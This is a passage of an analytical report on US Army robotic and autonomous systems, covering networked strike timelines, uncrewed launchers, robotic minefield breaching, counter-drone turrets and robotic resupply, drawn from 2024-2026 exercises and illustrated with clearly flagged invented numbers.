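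The manufacturer's video doesn't show whether the crew can release the robots from inside the vehicle or how soldiers controlled them. If someone has to climb out to unload them, that soldier faces some of the danger the robots are supposed to remove. The robots also take up space where a Bradley often carries explosive reactive armor, so a crew may have to give up some protection for better reconnaissance.

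Public tests have been smaller than the word "swarm" suggests. Army Recognition's *U.S. Army tests FireAnt anti-tank ground robot* describes a three-day trial in Texas in October 2025. According to Swarmbotics AI, the robot's maker, a squad-sized unit operated 10 FireAnts, roughly one per soldier. The company talks about working out how to use hundreds. Ground robots are also slow scouts. Forces News notes that a drone crosses a trench in seconds, while a ground robot has to find a way through. Ground robots are better suited to watching one place for a long time than to searching a wide area.

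Launched effects search much farther ahead. These are drones that a helicopter, plane or ground vehicle releases in flight or from a tube, so they start closer to the enemy and can go where a crew shouldn't. Some carry sensors or jammers, and others warheads. *Seeing Further, Striking Deeper* (Ballew, 2026) describes a demonstration at Capstone 6 in which two drones with infrared sensors found and reported a target and a third destroyed it. The Army plans to field the attacking version in fiscal 2027. *Army Accelerates Long Range Launched Effects* (Buchanan and Thovson, 2026) reports that the Army has also chosen three companies to supply long-range launched effects, with first deliveries planned for 2026.

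Ballew's account comes from the Army and describes a success. It doesn't cover how many launched effects failed to find anything, or how they would fare against air defenses that fire at them.

### From detection to strike

A scout's report is useful only if someone can act on it in time. In Ziller's brigade of the 82nd Airborne Division, junior paratroopers watched drone video, wrote target coordinates in notebooks and read them out to one command post, which relayed them to the next (Ziller, 2026, *The Last Mile of Pentagon Reform Runs Through the Brigade*).

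Suppose a drone films an enemy rocket launcher driving along a road at 20 km/h. The table shows each step of the strike. The airspace times are rounded from figures the Army gave after Capstone 6, and all the others are invented round numbers.

| Step | What happens | Voice and paper | Linked software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Someone notices the launcher in the video | 1 minute | Seconds |
| Report | Its position reaches the artillery | 4 minutes | Seconds |
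| Confirm | A person checks what it is and who is nearby | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Choose a weapon | The staff picks a gun or launcher within range | 3 minutes | Seconds |
| Clear the airspace | The staff keeps aircraft out of the rocket's path | 45 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Approve | A commander authorizes the strike | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Fire | The crew aims and the rocket flies | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
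| **Time to impact** | | **58 minutes** | **About 10 minutes** |
| Assess | A drone checks the damage | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |

The enemy launcher travels about 19 km in 58 minutes and 3.3 km in ten, so a rocket aimed at the first reported position would miss in either case. The launcher moves about 670 meters during the two minutes of aiming and flight alone. The drone therefore has to keep following the launcher, and the artillery has to wait until it stops, aim ahead of it, or use a weapon that can change course.

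Software helps most with reporting, choosing a weapon and clearing the airspace, because these steps mainly involve passing on and comparing information. Under current American practice, people still confirm the target and approve the strike. Physical processes limit how quickly aiming, flight and assessment can happen. For example, a drone may have to wait for smoke to clear before it can see the result. A good staff can also overlap steps, such as clearing the airspace while someone confirms the target, which would bring the faster strike down to about eight minutes.

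Clearing airspace for a strike takes so long because a rocket or shell climbs high enough to hit a friendly helicopter or drone in flight. Cronen and Rich call airspace a finite resource in *Army Airspace Management During Large-Scale Combat Operations* (2022), and robotic units will add many more aircraft to it. Drones could therefore slow strikes unless the software that manages the airspace can keep up with the added traffic.

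### What the Army's exercises measured

The Army is trying to connect all these steps through Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). It replaces separate systems for artillery, supply and airspace with shared data, which soldiers use through apps on phones, tablets and command-post computers. Dozens of companies supply its parts.

The 4th Infantry Division first fired a howitzer using the Army's next-generation command-and-control (C2) prototype in September 2025 (Heininger, 2025, *‘It’s about lethal formations’*). By February 2026, the division had gone from one networked artillery system to six (Defense One, 2026, *Army moves to link a full division with its next-gen C2 prototype*). In the same exercise, a howitzer fired at a target identified from Marine Corps data, a kind of integration that Breaking Defense (2026) describes as historically very difficult. These firings show that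 the connections work, but not how much faster they make a division in battle.

Capstone 6 was a harder test, in which more than 8,500 soldiers of the division faced a live opponent that could act freely. Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026) reports that the exercise involved more than 90 technologies and quotes the division's commander, Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, as expecting nine days of continuous fighting.

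The clearest result, and the largest time reduction in the table above, is in managing airspace. *When Seconds Count* (Ballew, 2026) reports that a well-trained team needed more than 45 minutes to separate aircraft from artillery fire, and that new software cut this to under five. But the Army still planned to fully integrate drones and launched effects, the aircraft robotic units will use most, into the system. The article doesn't say how many strikes the figure covers or how often the software made a mistake.

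Maj. Walt Ange, who led the division's air-ground coordination team, told The Washington Times (2025) that strike decisions had gone "from minutes to, right now, seconds." According to that article, checking the airspace, friendly troops and weapon used to take up to 20 minutes. Seven months later, the Army said that checking the airspace alone had taken more than 45 minutes. The two figures may describe strikes of different difficulty, but the time saved is hard to judge without a consistent starting point.

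Claims of targeting in "seconds" also predate NGC2. Army leaders made one after the first Project Convergence in 2020, according to Defense Daily's *Army Sees Success At Project Convergence*, and Defense One's *Targeting time shrinks from minutes to seconds in Army experiment* reported another in 2024. Yet in 2026, after spending about 3,500 hours connecting drones, software and artillery, Ziller's paratroopers still had to pass some targeting data by hand, and the result was too slow for combat in the Middle East. The Army has repeatedly shown that a fast strike is possible, but it has had much more trouble giving ordinary brigades the engineers and working connections to repeat it.

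The networks will also have to work under attack. The opposing force at Capstone 6 used jammers, but the Army was still developing its computer models of broken and intermittent connections, according to Borgeson's *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (2026). An experiment in March 2026 did test targeting over degraded links between three states, but its final long-range strikes were simulated, as the U.S. Army's *CDF CFWE tackles DDIL, Interoperability to execute Fires* reports.

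Ellis called NGC2 "functional but not optimized" in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). The Army still declared it ready for wider use, starting with I Corps headquarters, before its independent evaluators had finalized their results. That risk is reasonable because the Army can keep improving the software, as long as units can still call for artillery the old way.

### Launchers without a crew

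Radar can trace a rocket's path back to its launcher, so the launcher has to leave before the enemy fires back. Typhon, the Army's current truck-based system for Tomahawk cruise missiles, does this poorly. Defense-Aerospace's *RCCTO targets CAML prototypes in 18 months* compares Typhon's mobility to that of a small fixed site.

The planned alternative is the Common Autonomous Multi-Domain Launcher (CAML), a truck that can drive and fire with nobody aboard. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army asks industry to prototype mobile air-carried missile launchers* (2025) describes a heavy version for Tomahawks and Patriot interceptors and a medium one for the Army's standard artillery rockets. Without a crew to feed or protect, a launcher could sit hidden in woods for days, drive to a firing point on command, shoot and move to another hiding place. It is also better suited to a weak data link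 than a robot with a machine gun, because it needs only a short message giving a position and permission to fire.

People would still have to do much of the work, so taking the crew out of the cab would move some of its members farther back. A pod of artillery rockets weighs more than two tons, so someone has to bring new ones, though the medium CAML is supposed to have an autonomous resupply vehicle. Mechanics have to reach a truck that breaks down, and soldiers may have to guard one that holds several expensive missiles.

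The schedule has slipped too. In December 2025 the Army wanted a complete CAML integrated and tested within 18 months of a contract, according to *PAE Fires seeking weapon system integrator for CAML* (Minadeo, 2025). In August 2026 it gave the Georgia Tech Research Institute an estimated 36 months to integrate the prototype. *Army selects Georgia Tech Research Institute as Weapon Systems Integrator* (U.S. Army, 2026) adds that the project doesn't yet include a decision to produce the launcher.

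Those 36 months end around August 2029, almost a year after the fiscal 2028 deadline for the Army's priority autonomous systems. The corps-level autonomous fires unit that LaNeve wants from FASCOM may therefore have to start with something else, possibly a vehicle that industry already offers. One example is the Oshkosh truck in TWZ's *Autonomous Launchers Make Impact As Army Requirements Grow*, which can fire the same artillery rockets with or without a crew. The Army hasn't said how many launchers the unit will have or who will find its targets. A sensible design would pair the launchers with long-range launched effects, because a corps attacks targets far beyond what any scout on the ground can see.

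### Does faster mean better?

Finding more targets and striking them faster both help a unit hit more, but its ammunition limits how many it can hit. Driscoll, then the Army secretary, was therefore only partly right when he said after Capstone 6 that the side that can sense a target, process the data and strike the fastest "wins." For example, a unit with 40 rockets a day (all the numbers in this part are invented) finds 30 targets but hits only 15, because half of them move before the rockets arrive. If faster strikes catch 80 percent of the targets, it hits 24. If it also finds 40 targets, it hits 32. Finding more than 40 adds no hits because the unit has no rockets left, so it gains more by choosing the 40 most important targets.

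Software can already suggest hundreds of ways to match weapons to targets when a commander needs only one good one. In a 2025 Air Force experiment, two companies' programs each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 such problems in an hour, according to the Pentagon. That is around 300 solutions per problem.

More sensors can even reduce the number of hits. Suppose the unit gets 100 reports a day, half of them false, and its reviewers catch nine in ten of the false ones. They approve 50 real targets and 5 false ones, so about 4 of the 40 rockets are fired at false targets. With four times as many sensors and reports, the same reviewers have to hurry and catch only half of the false reports. They approve 200 real targets and 100 false ones, so about 13 rockets are wasted. The unit would gain more by using some of the extra sensors to take a second look at reported targets.

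Faster strikes help mainly against targets that stop for a few minutes and then move on, such as rocket launchers, air-defense radars and columns of vehicles. A howitzer crew that fires and leaves within five minutes escapes a ten-minute strike just as it would a 58-minute one, so even a large cut in strike time can achieve nothing if the crew still leaves first. A faster strike also gains little against a bunker, which doesn't move. The enemy can also adapt by using decoys, which become more useful against an opponent who shoots quickly because he has less time to notice that they are fake.

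A fast headquarters may also be fragile. Jensen and Strohmeyer, in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, recommend smaller staffs supported by AI, but want those staffs to include people who can check the AI's recommendations and take over if the network fails. A smaller staff is harder for the enemy to find, but it may have too few people to run the artillery by radio and paper map. The Army would have to practice working this way regularly, with the software switched off.

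A faster process can still leave time for a careful decision. In the earlier example, linked software saves 48 minutes, nearly all of it on passing messages and clearing airspace. A commander could give ten of those minutes to the person who confirms the target, keep a drone overhead, and still fire more than half an hour sooner than before.

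## Would robots let armies maneuver again?

Robots can open a lane through wire and mines, as American soldiers showed in several trials in 2026. None of the public accounts describes a live opponent jamming the robots or hunting them with drones as they worked. The trials support the claim that robots can replace soldiers during the most dangerous minutes of an attack, but they are much weaker evidence that attacks on a prepared defense will start to succeed again.

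Armies take ground by maneuver, but mines and drones in Ukraine have made it slow and increased losses. Breaching a minefield under fire is a good test of whether robots can change that, because few tasks cause an attacker heavier losses. The US Army assumes it could lose half of the force assigned to a deliberate breach, according to *The US Army goes into the breach* (Sampson, 2026). A robot that spared some of those soldiers would be worth having even if it changed nothing else.

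### How a breach works

A minefield rarely stops an army by itself, because engineers can clear a lane if they have time. Its purpose is to hold attackers in place while the defenders shoot at them. The US Army therefore divides a breach into five steps, and clearing the mines is only the fourth.

1. Suppress the defenders, so that they can't aim at the people near the obstacle. Artillery, tanks and machine guns do this today, and the machine gunners have to be close enough to see the enemy position. Attack drones or armed ground robots would let them stay farther back. A drone that destroys a bunker does more than suppress it, but each drone explodes only once, and a gunner it missed can fire again before the next one arrives.

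2. Obscure the site with smoke. Mortar crews fire smoke shells, or soldiers set off canisters near the obstacle. A drone can drop the canisters instead, and Young and Winstead list a smoke generator among the loads an ORIGIN can carry. The smoke also hinders the attacker's own robots, because it interferes with their lidar and can hide the lane from their operators.

3. Secure the site against counterattack. Infantry or tanks take positions beside the obstacle, within range of almost every weapon the defender has. Armed robots could take some of these positions. The attacker now also has to shoot down the small drones that will come for the engineers.

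4. Reduce the obstacle, which means opening a lane through it. This step exposes engineers the most. On foot, they throw a grappling hook to drag at wire and tripwires, then crawl forward with a Bangalore torpedo, a long tube full of explosive. With vehicles, they fire a line charge, in which a rocket pulls a string of explosives across the minefield. The Army has used its standard line charge for nearly 40 years, as Richardson (2026), in *Autonomous Breaching System will surpass legacy systems to enhance breaching operations*, explains. Someone then has to check the lane for remaining mines and mark its edges. Robots could in principle do all of this.

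5. Assault through the lane. The troops pass through a gap a few meters wide, and any defenders who are left know exactly where they will come out. Robots can go first, but soldiers have to follow them if the army wants the ground on the far side.

The Army has also developed a more precise way to clear a lane. Drones find individual mines with visible-light and infrared cameras, and the system destroys them without a line charge. This saves explosives, but the software has to find nearly every mine. Volcano, an American mine dispenser, can scatter up to 960 mines over about 32 acres (Sampson, *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying*, 2026). If the mines lie evenly, a hypothetical lane 8 meters wide and 100 meters long would contain about six. Software with a hypothetical 90 percent chance of finding each mine would find all six only about half the time. A heavy machine therefore still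 has to drive the lane before soldiers do, a step engineers call proofing.

### What opposed the robots in the trials

| Trial | What the robots did | Opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Project Convergence Capstone 4, California, March 2024 | Led attacks by infantry and cavalry | Targets in the live-fire attack; a live opposing force in other exercises, with no mention of jamming |
| Ripsaw demonstration, reported in February 2026 | Towed and fired a line charge | None |
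| 82nd Airborne Division, Louisiana, March 2026 | Mostly carried supplies | A live opposing force, with no mention of jamming against the vehicles |
| 101st Airborne Division, Louisiana, April 2026 | Breached a defended trench | Targets, some of them standing in for jammers |
| Project Sandhills 2.0, North Carolina, August 2026 | Cleared lanes and shot down drones | Target drones |

The 101st's trial came closest to a complete breach. It took place at the end of a rotation by the division's 3rd Mobile Brigade at the Joint Readiness Training Center, where brigades fight a permanent opposing force. The brigade's commander, Col. Ryan Bell, told reporters he had instructed a company commander to make the breach "uncontested" for the riflemen, according to *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation* (Wright, 2026).

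The company commander first attacked the defender's jammers and sensors with small drones carried forward by a larger one. Another 25 attack drones hit the bunkers and machine guns in waves of five. More drones dropped smoke and blew gaps in the coiled wire, and two ground robots brought 28-pound explosive charges to clear the mines and the rest of the wire. The riflemen went in only after all of this.

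Bell said the breach took 35 drones and a little over 100 pounds of explosive, and cost less than three artillery barrages. But every drone needed its own operator, according to Breaking Defense's *How one US Army brigade is learning to sacrifice robots* (2026), and Bell wanted sturdier ground robots that wouldn't get stuck. The brigade had brought 228 one-way attack drones to Louisiana, so the 25 in this one company's attack equaled more than a tenth of its supply. Bell said the challenge in the exercise as a whole was "making sure you don't run out," according to DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach* (2026).

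The company fired live ammunition, so its enemy consisted of targets, and nobody shot at the ground robots or moved a machine gun after the reconnaissance drones had left. Destroying the jammers first was a sensible plan, but it requires finding all of them, and a real defender would keep some switched off until the robots came. Geronimo had used electronic warfare against the brigade earlier in the rotation. By Bell's account, the rotation tested robotic breaching and jamming separately.

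### Pickup trucks and line charges

In Project Sandhills 2.0, the 20th Engineer Brigade also used four Ford F-250 pickups that Forterra had equipped to drive themselves. Soldiers drew routes on a screen and sent trucks down a lane to make the breach, according to the U.S. Army. One truck fired a line charge filled with explosive slurry, and a company called Safe Pro AI searched aerial images for hidden mines.

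Two of the trucks carried a turret with a 12-gauge shotgun to shoot down drones. Roaten reports in *US Army to experiment with C-UAS for autonomous breaching vehicles* that the idea came from Ukraine. The project's first vehicle, a converted utility buggy called the Lancer, went there in 2025 without such protection. A senior sergeant in the engineer brigade said the experience convinced them they needed it.

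The turret finds drones by sound and camera, and a person authorizes the shot. Its maker gives a range of 10 to 100 meters. If a drone flies at 100 km/h, an ordinary speed assumed here for illustration, it closes from 100 meters to 10 in just over three seconds, so the person would have to decide almost at once or give permission in advance. Axios' *At Fort Bragg, a jam session for a "new era of warfare"* (2026) describes the turret destroying two flying targets, but five drones arriving together from different directions would be a much better test.

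Col. Jeff Burges, the brigade's commander, told reporters, "Gone are the days of a soldier running with a grapnel hook." That is premature, but the pickups could have an advantage over the Army's armored breaching vehicle, which costs millions of dollars and carries a crew. A burst of machine-gun fire can stop an unarmored pickup, but an army could send several and accept losing most of them. Using cheap trucks makes sense only if the wrecks don't block the lane, so the attacker needs a way to push them aside or has to open more than one lane.

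The Ripsaw demonstration used a heavier machine, an uncrewed tracked vehicle called the Ripsaw M5 with driving software from Overland AI. It towed a line charge toward an earth bank with concrete barriers in front (The Washington Times, 2026). A drone spread smoke, the trailer tilted upward, and the charge blasted a path without exposing a crew to the shock wave. In June 2026, engineers of the Oregon National Guard tried the lightest version, a drone that carried a live Bangalore torpedo to a wire obstacle in gusts of 25 miles per hour. The engineers took cover before the torpedo exploded and opened a path.

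These trials show that machines can carry out most of the fourth step and some of the second. The Army now wants to know whether they can do this work against resistance. In July 2026 it selected Caterpillar, Forterra, IDV USA and Overland AI for the Engineer Autonomous Breaching Capability. The machines must breach complex obstacles under enemy observation and fire, with the operator out of sight (John, 2026, *U.S. Army selects four contractors for Engineer Autonomous Breaching Capability*). The companies proposed systems ranging from self-driving commercial equipment to purpose-built robots. In September Forterra (2026) announced that it was a prime contractor, with a system meant to scout, clear, proof and mark a lane.

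The program ends with an assessment by a regular unit in early 2027, which will inform the decision on production. The Army didn't disclose the value of the awards and hadn't decided whether to reduce the number of companies later, according to Breaking Defense's *Army selects four companies for new autonomous breaching program* (2026). The assessment will be useful if the defenders are free to jam the machines and attack them with drones, and if the Army counts failed lanes as well as successful ones.

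### Whole battalions and brigades

The first battalion live-fire attack with an integrated robotics platoon took place in the California desert at Capstone 4 in 2024. The platoon, from Fort Moore, joined a parachute infantry battalion for the attack and also supported a cavalry squadron in exercises against the training center's opposing force. A live-fire attack is largely scripted because everyone has to know where the bullets will go. It can test whether a battalion keeps its robots and soldiers out of each other's way, but not whether the robots can surprise an enemy.

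In March 2026 the 82nd Airborne Division's 3rd Brigade, about 3,000 paratroopers, took four of Overland AI's Ultra vehicles to the Joint Readiness Training Center. The vehicles made more than 50 autonomous runs, several of them over 9 km, according to Modern War Institute's *Autonomous Ground Vehicles and the Sustainment Problem*. One run brought supplies 8 km to a sniper team that had gone 36 hours without food. The same mission also used a vehicle as a decoy. The brigade cut the time to distribute supplies on its drop zone by 52 percent.

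This is a better test of reliability than a single demonstration, though the article doesn't report how many runs needed human help. It is a weak test of maneuver, because the paratroopers still did the attacking and the vehicles helped mainly by carrying supplies.

When Gen. Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, visited the rotation, he said that one rotation, which he didn't identify, had been "300% more lethal using the machines," according to Axios' *Inside the 82nd Airborne's machine-fueled fight* (2026). The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the Army counted or which unit it used for comparison. Lethality is also a poor measure of maneuver, because a brigade could destroy four times as many targets and still be unable to cross the minefield in front of it.

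### How many robots change a brigade?

The best argument that these small trials underestimate robots comes from two retired soldiers, Col. Dave Rowland and Command Sgt. Maj. Brian Hester, in a Modern War Institute article of September 29, 2026. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) summarizes it. Because a brigade that concentrates its forces is now easy to find and hit, Rowland and Hester want autonomous machines to scout ahead for enemy positions, obstacles and usable routes. Other machines would jam, deceive or shoot down drones, and others would bring supplies across exposed ground. They argue that robots change how the whole brigade fights only when there are enough of them doing enough different jobs.

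Both men have reasons to favor robots. Hester was the senior enlisted leader of Army Futures Command (Thompson, 2024, *Leading the way to Soldier readiness*), which led the campaign for robotic formations. Rowland coauthored the article on the 82nd's rotation, which urges the Army to field many more such vehicles. His biography in the article lists no employer.

That earlier article applies the same reasoning to supply. With four vehicles, a brigade can try a few tasks, but with 20 it could assign them to several units and build its daily routine around them. Nobody has tested this with 20 vehicles, so it remains a prediction.

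A simple calculation with invented numbers suggests why the prediction could be right for a breach. Suppose the defenders can destroy six robots while they cross the ground in front of a minefield, and any others get through. The last column shows what happens if the defenders can destroy 12.

| Robots sent | Get through if defenders can stop 6 | Get through if defenders can stop 12 |
|---|---|---|
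| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 12 | 6 | 0 |
| 16 | 10 | 4 |

Rowland and Hester are right that a small trial can mislead. An army that tests four robots will conclude that they don't work, although 12 would succeed against the weaker defense. But the number needed depends on the defender, who can raise it by buying more drones. The attacker can lower it with artillery and jamming. If these leave the defenders able to stop only two robots, eight robots achieve as much as 12 would have without that help.

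Bell's experience supports the scale argument for attack drones. He called one or two drones in a company a niche capability, but said that 20 a day give it an entirely new form of combat power. His plans assume 20 drones to attack a platoon's position and 30 to breach a trench. There is less evidence for ground robots, since his company used only two. Oliverio notes that the Army's research shows why the ambition will be hard to turn into a battlefield capability. The 101st ran into two of the difficulties, having too few soldiers to fly so many drones one by one and too few workshops to build them.

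### Who gains when both sides have robots?

Defenders can have robots too. The opposing force in Louisiana used two robotic vehicles against the same brigade of the 101st as early as September 2021, according to Heaton's (2021) *Project Origin robotic vehicles join JRTC rotation in historic first*.

Optimists believe that expendable robotic scouts and breachers will make offensives viable again. A commander who doesn't have to fear losing half his engineers can try several lanes at once and push his troops through whichever one opens. If this is right, attackers with plenty of robots should break prepared defenses more often, and fronts should move faster as both sides acquire more machines. Operation Vivaldi fits the first prediction, since Ukraine's Third Army Corps drove back a larger, dug-in enemy. It fits the second less well, because the corps gained at most 277 square kilometers in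 more than half a year.

Pessimists expect cheap sensors, mines and drones to help defenders more than attackers. They would predict that most breaching robots will be destroyed before they reach the obstacle, and that fronts will move slowly however many robots each side has. A good deal of evidence fits this view. When the 82nd's reconnaissance soldiers had to defend a mock town in March, they planned to use drones to destroy the enemy's line charges from a distance. One soldier said that using drones "kind of feels like cheating." A line charge on a robotic trailer would be just as easy to hit, although its loss would kill nobody.

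When the 101st's brigade was defending, a truck-mounted electronic warfare system helped it work out where Geronimo was going to breach. The system also picked up signals from Geronimo's robots, which showed where they were being dropped off. A breach depends on the defender not knowing where to send his reserves, and the robots' transmissions can reveal the location before the attacker starts clearing mines.

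Automation also makes it safer to lay mines. In May 2026 soldiers in Michigan fired a driverless version of the Volcano dispenser by remote control, and it later laid two minefields with nobody on board, using inert mines at least in the first test. Forterra, whose software drives the Sandhills trucks, also worked on this truck. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that one team in the Army's autonomy purchasing office handles both breaching and laying obstacles. The defender also benefits because a mine can lie still for weeks without transmitting, while a breaching robot has to move and usually has to transmit. The attacker's main advantage is that he needs only a lane, which in the earlier example takes up about a fifth of an acre of the 32 acres that one truck can mine.

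The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that how armies use their forces explains the results of battles better than their equipment does. In his account, good attackers disperse, use cover, and move in small groups while others suppress the enemy, and good defenders spread out in depth and keep reserves. In the spring of 1918, the Germans broke through the British lines using the weapons of World War I, a war known for stalemate. In July 1944, when tanks were supposed to have restored mobility, massed British armor failed against a deep German defense in Operation Goodwood. Biddle's 2023 essay *Back in the Trenches* applies the argument to Ukraine, whose troops advanced quickly against thin Russian defenses near Kharkiv in 2022 but slowly against deep ones the next year.

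If Biddle is right, the same robots should produce very different results depending on who uses them and how. The fighting near Lyman seems to fit this prediction. Vivaldi's mix of robots, aircraft and infantry gained ground, while the later attack by robots alone reportedly failed. The two may have differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

During the 101st's rotation, one of its battalions walked more than 17 km around Geronimo without being noticed, and two companies of another got 22 km behind it. Bell credited disciplined infantry, helped by drones and electronic warfare. His units hid by staying off their radios, sometimes for hours. They maneuvered successfully under constant surveillance and didn't need a breach. Sending ground robots ahead would be hard to combine with this tactic, because a robot that someone has to steer by radio would have broken the silence.

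Biddle's view fits the evidence best, but it is also the hardest to disprove, because after any battle someone can say that the loser used his forces badly. An army could test the three views by having several brigades, with and without robots, attack the same defense, equipped with jammers and drones. If the robots help every brigade, the optimists are right. If they help only the well-trained brigades, Biddle is right. If the attacks fail either way, the pessimists have the better case. Until then, it seems safest to assume that equal numbers of robots on both sides favor the defender, and that a skillful attacker can sometimes overcome the disadvantage.

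### Holding ground, clearing buildings and taking prisoners

The Army doesn't expect machines to replace the assault. *Disrupt, Strike, Assault and Endure* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Army's new guide, *How the Army Fights*, treats assault as one of four pillars of warfare, alongside disrupting, striking and enduring. The tasks that follow a breach suggest that the Army is right.

Robots can guard ground that is easy to watch. Bell used a Hunter WOLF, a ground robot with a machine gun, to help protect his howitzers behind friendly lines and cover areas where he had no soldiers. This freed infantry for the attack. A captured trench, however, needs soldiers first, to search it and repair the defenses so that they face the other way. After that, robots could do much of the guarding, as long as soldiers are near enough to replace a dead battery or help them.

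Inside buildings, robots can scout ahead of soldiers. At Capstone 4, the soldiers who steered the robot dogs went in with the lead squad and told it what was behind a wall or up a flight of stairs. That could save the life of the first soldier through the door. But the robots didn't reduce the number of people in the building, because the squad and the operators still had to enter.

A drone can lead prisoners away, as one did near Kharkiv in 2025, but it can't search them for weapons, bandage the wounded or stop them from changing their minds about surrendering. A force that sends only machines therefore needs a plan for getting prisoners off the battlefield and people to receive them, or soldiers who surrender may be left stranded there.

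### How far the fifth assumption holds

The fifth assumption was that soldiers can advance with fewer losses if machines make contact with the enemy. It holds reasonably well for the few minutes when engineers would otherwise be at the wire. Machines have repeatedly done the engineers' work in trials, and if an enemy destroys a robot there, the attacker loses equipment and time but no crew.

Robotic breaching is not proven to reduce casualties across the whole attack. Soldiers still have to wait behind the robots, within reach of enemy drones, and then go through the lane. No public trial has measured losses during that wait or compared casualties in robotic and ordinary breaches. A slow breach could move the losses from the engineers to the infantry.

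A commander who has breaching robots today should still use them, because the alternative is to send engineers, but he should not promise his superiors a faster advance. He should open at least two lanes, keep a crewed breaching vehicle in reserve, and hold the assault force well back and dispersed until a lane is clear.

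## How would protection and supply change?

Soldiers waiting for a robot to clear a lane are within reach of enemy drones. Robots can help protect them by standing guard, drawing fire and shooting drones down, but so far robots have protected people mainly by carrying supplies in their place. That very probably saves lives, but no army has published the casualty figures that would show how many.

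Force protection is the military term for keeping one's own troops alive. A unit needs warning of attacks, ways to hide from them, and weapons against drones. It should also keep people out of exposed places whenever a machine can go instead.

### Warning and hiding

Guard duty takes a lot of people. If a hypothetical company of 120 posts two soldiers at each of six points in three shifts a night, 36 of them lose sleep. A February 2026 briefing by the U.S. Army's autonomy purchasing office proposes robotic sentries with cameras and microphones, small drones on tethers, and automatic alerts to headquarters. A tether can supply power to keep a drone up for hours, but anyone who sees the tethered drone can tell where the unit is.

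Like all recognition software, robot sentries will raise false alarms, because most of what moves near a camp at night is harmless. If 19 of 20 alerts are deer, soldiers will soon stop checking them. Robots can therefore replace most guards in empty country but fewer in a village, and some soldiers have to stay close enough to respond.

Robots make better decoys than inflatable tanks because they move, give off heat and transmit radio signals. If an enemy with 12 attack drones can't tell four real vehicles from eight decoys, on average only four of his drones will go after real vehicles. The benefit disappears once he can tell them apart, so a decoy has to copy the real vehicle's signals and behavior as well as its shape. No public trial has measured how much fire robotic decoys draw.

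Smoke can hide a unit too, and using a robot to lay it spares a soldier from a very exposed job. But smoke also blocks the cameras in the unit's own drone defenses.

### Seconds to shoot down a drone

In May 2026, soldiers at Fort Bragg tested ammunition against FPV drones flying at more than 40 miles per hour, according to Unmanned Airspace's *US Army tests ammunition and soldiers' protection skills against drones* (2026). At 40 miles per hour, a drone crosses the 10-to-100-meter range of the Edda, the shotgun turret on the Sandhills pickups, in about five seconds.

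The gun itself uses part of that time. The makers of a different turret, demonstrated at Fort Hood in March, said it detected, tracked and hit drones in less than three seconds (Defence Industry Europe's *Echodyne and Moog demonstrate reconfigurable weapon platform for counter-drone missions*). If the Edda took three seconds, a person would have two seconds to decide, with no time for a second shot. Against several drones, the turret would have to start on the next target immediately. Axios reports that the Edda's maker is working on a belt-fed version, which would help with ammunition but wouldn't solve the shortage of time.

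This is why designers want the gun to fire automatically. The U.S. Army describes the Edda as having a "human-authorized effector," meaning that the gun needs a person's permission to fire. A soldier might approve every shot, or he might switch the turret on for ten minutes, watch it and switch it off if needed. The Army hasn't said which. In April 2026, the 1st Cavalry Division held a live-fire exercise called Golden Shield. In what the Army called the first live demonstration of its kind, an autonomous sensor on one vehicle identified a drone and sent an engagement command to an autonomous weapon on another, which destroyed the drone (Unmanned Airspace's *US Army tests “Golden Shield autonomous C-UAS capabilities*). In its statement on the exercise, the Army didn't say when a person gave permission.

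Authorizing a robot in advance to shoot at drones is easier to justify than authorizing one to shoot at people, since a mistake will usually destroy only a drone. But that drone could belong to the robot's own unit, and soldiers may be standing behind it. American rules already exempt some human-supervised defensive systems from senior review.

Earlier warning would make the choice less stark. A sensor that finds the same drone 1 km from the gun gives a person 50 seconds before the drone comes within range. Linking vehicles, as Golden Shield did, could provide that time if the sensor can tell friendly drones from hostile ones at that distance. But trees and hills often hide a low-flying drone until it is much closer, so a unit can't count on 50 seconds.

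The guns also have to work on the move. The US Army has tested software that helps a weapon on a moving vehicle hit a moving drone (Sampson, 2026, *US Army tests fire control software that helps moving vehicles kill drones*). A mass attack is harder to defend against. Russia sent about 15 FPV drones, along with artillery fire, against a single Ukrainian evacuation robot (Euromaidan Press, *Four ground robots for one evacuation*). If five drones arrived together, a turret that needs three seconds for each would stop one or two.

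### The last kilometers

Almost nobody disputes that robots should carry supplies. A platoon at the front needs water, ammunition and batteries every few days, and only a few routes lead to it, so an enemy with drones knows where to watch. Supplies can travel without a driver and sit in a ditch for six hours without harm. Ukrainian brigades already rely on robots for much of this work.

The US Army calls this stretch the "last tactical mile." In April 2026 it asked companies for a vehicle that could supply a rifle platoon and a company headquarters, travel on and off roads, operate without GPS, and emit few detectable signals (SOFX, *Army’s New Robotics Hub Seeks Dual-Role UGV for Resupply and Casualty Evacuation*, 2026). It chose six vendors in August, and a unit will assess the prototypes in early 2027 (John, *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations*, 2026).

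The best size for a carrier is an open question. The Hunter WOLF, which the 101st Airborne Division used in Louisiana, carries 2,800 pounds, four to six times the load of a typical Ukrainian robot. Ukraine is also trying larger machines, including a car-sized one that hauls 1.5 tons (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine’s ground robots just got much bigger*). Suppose one robot in five fails to arrive. A platoon supplied by one large robot gets nothing on one delivery day in five. If five small robots share the load and fail independently, the platoon gets nothing only once in about 3,000 delivery days. Both methods deliver the same amount on average, but a day with no delivery can leave soldiers without water. However, five robots need five drivers unless they can drive themselves.

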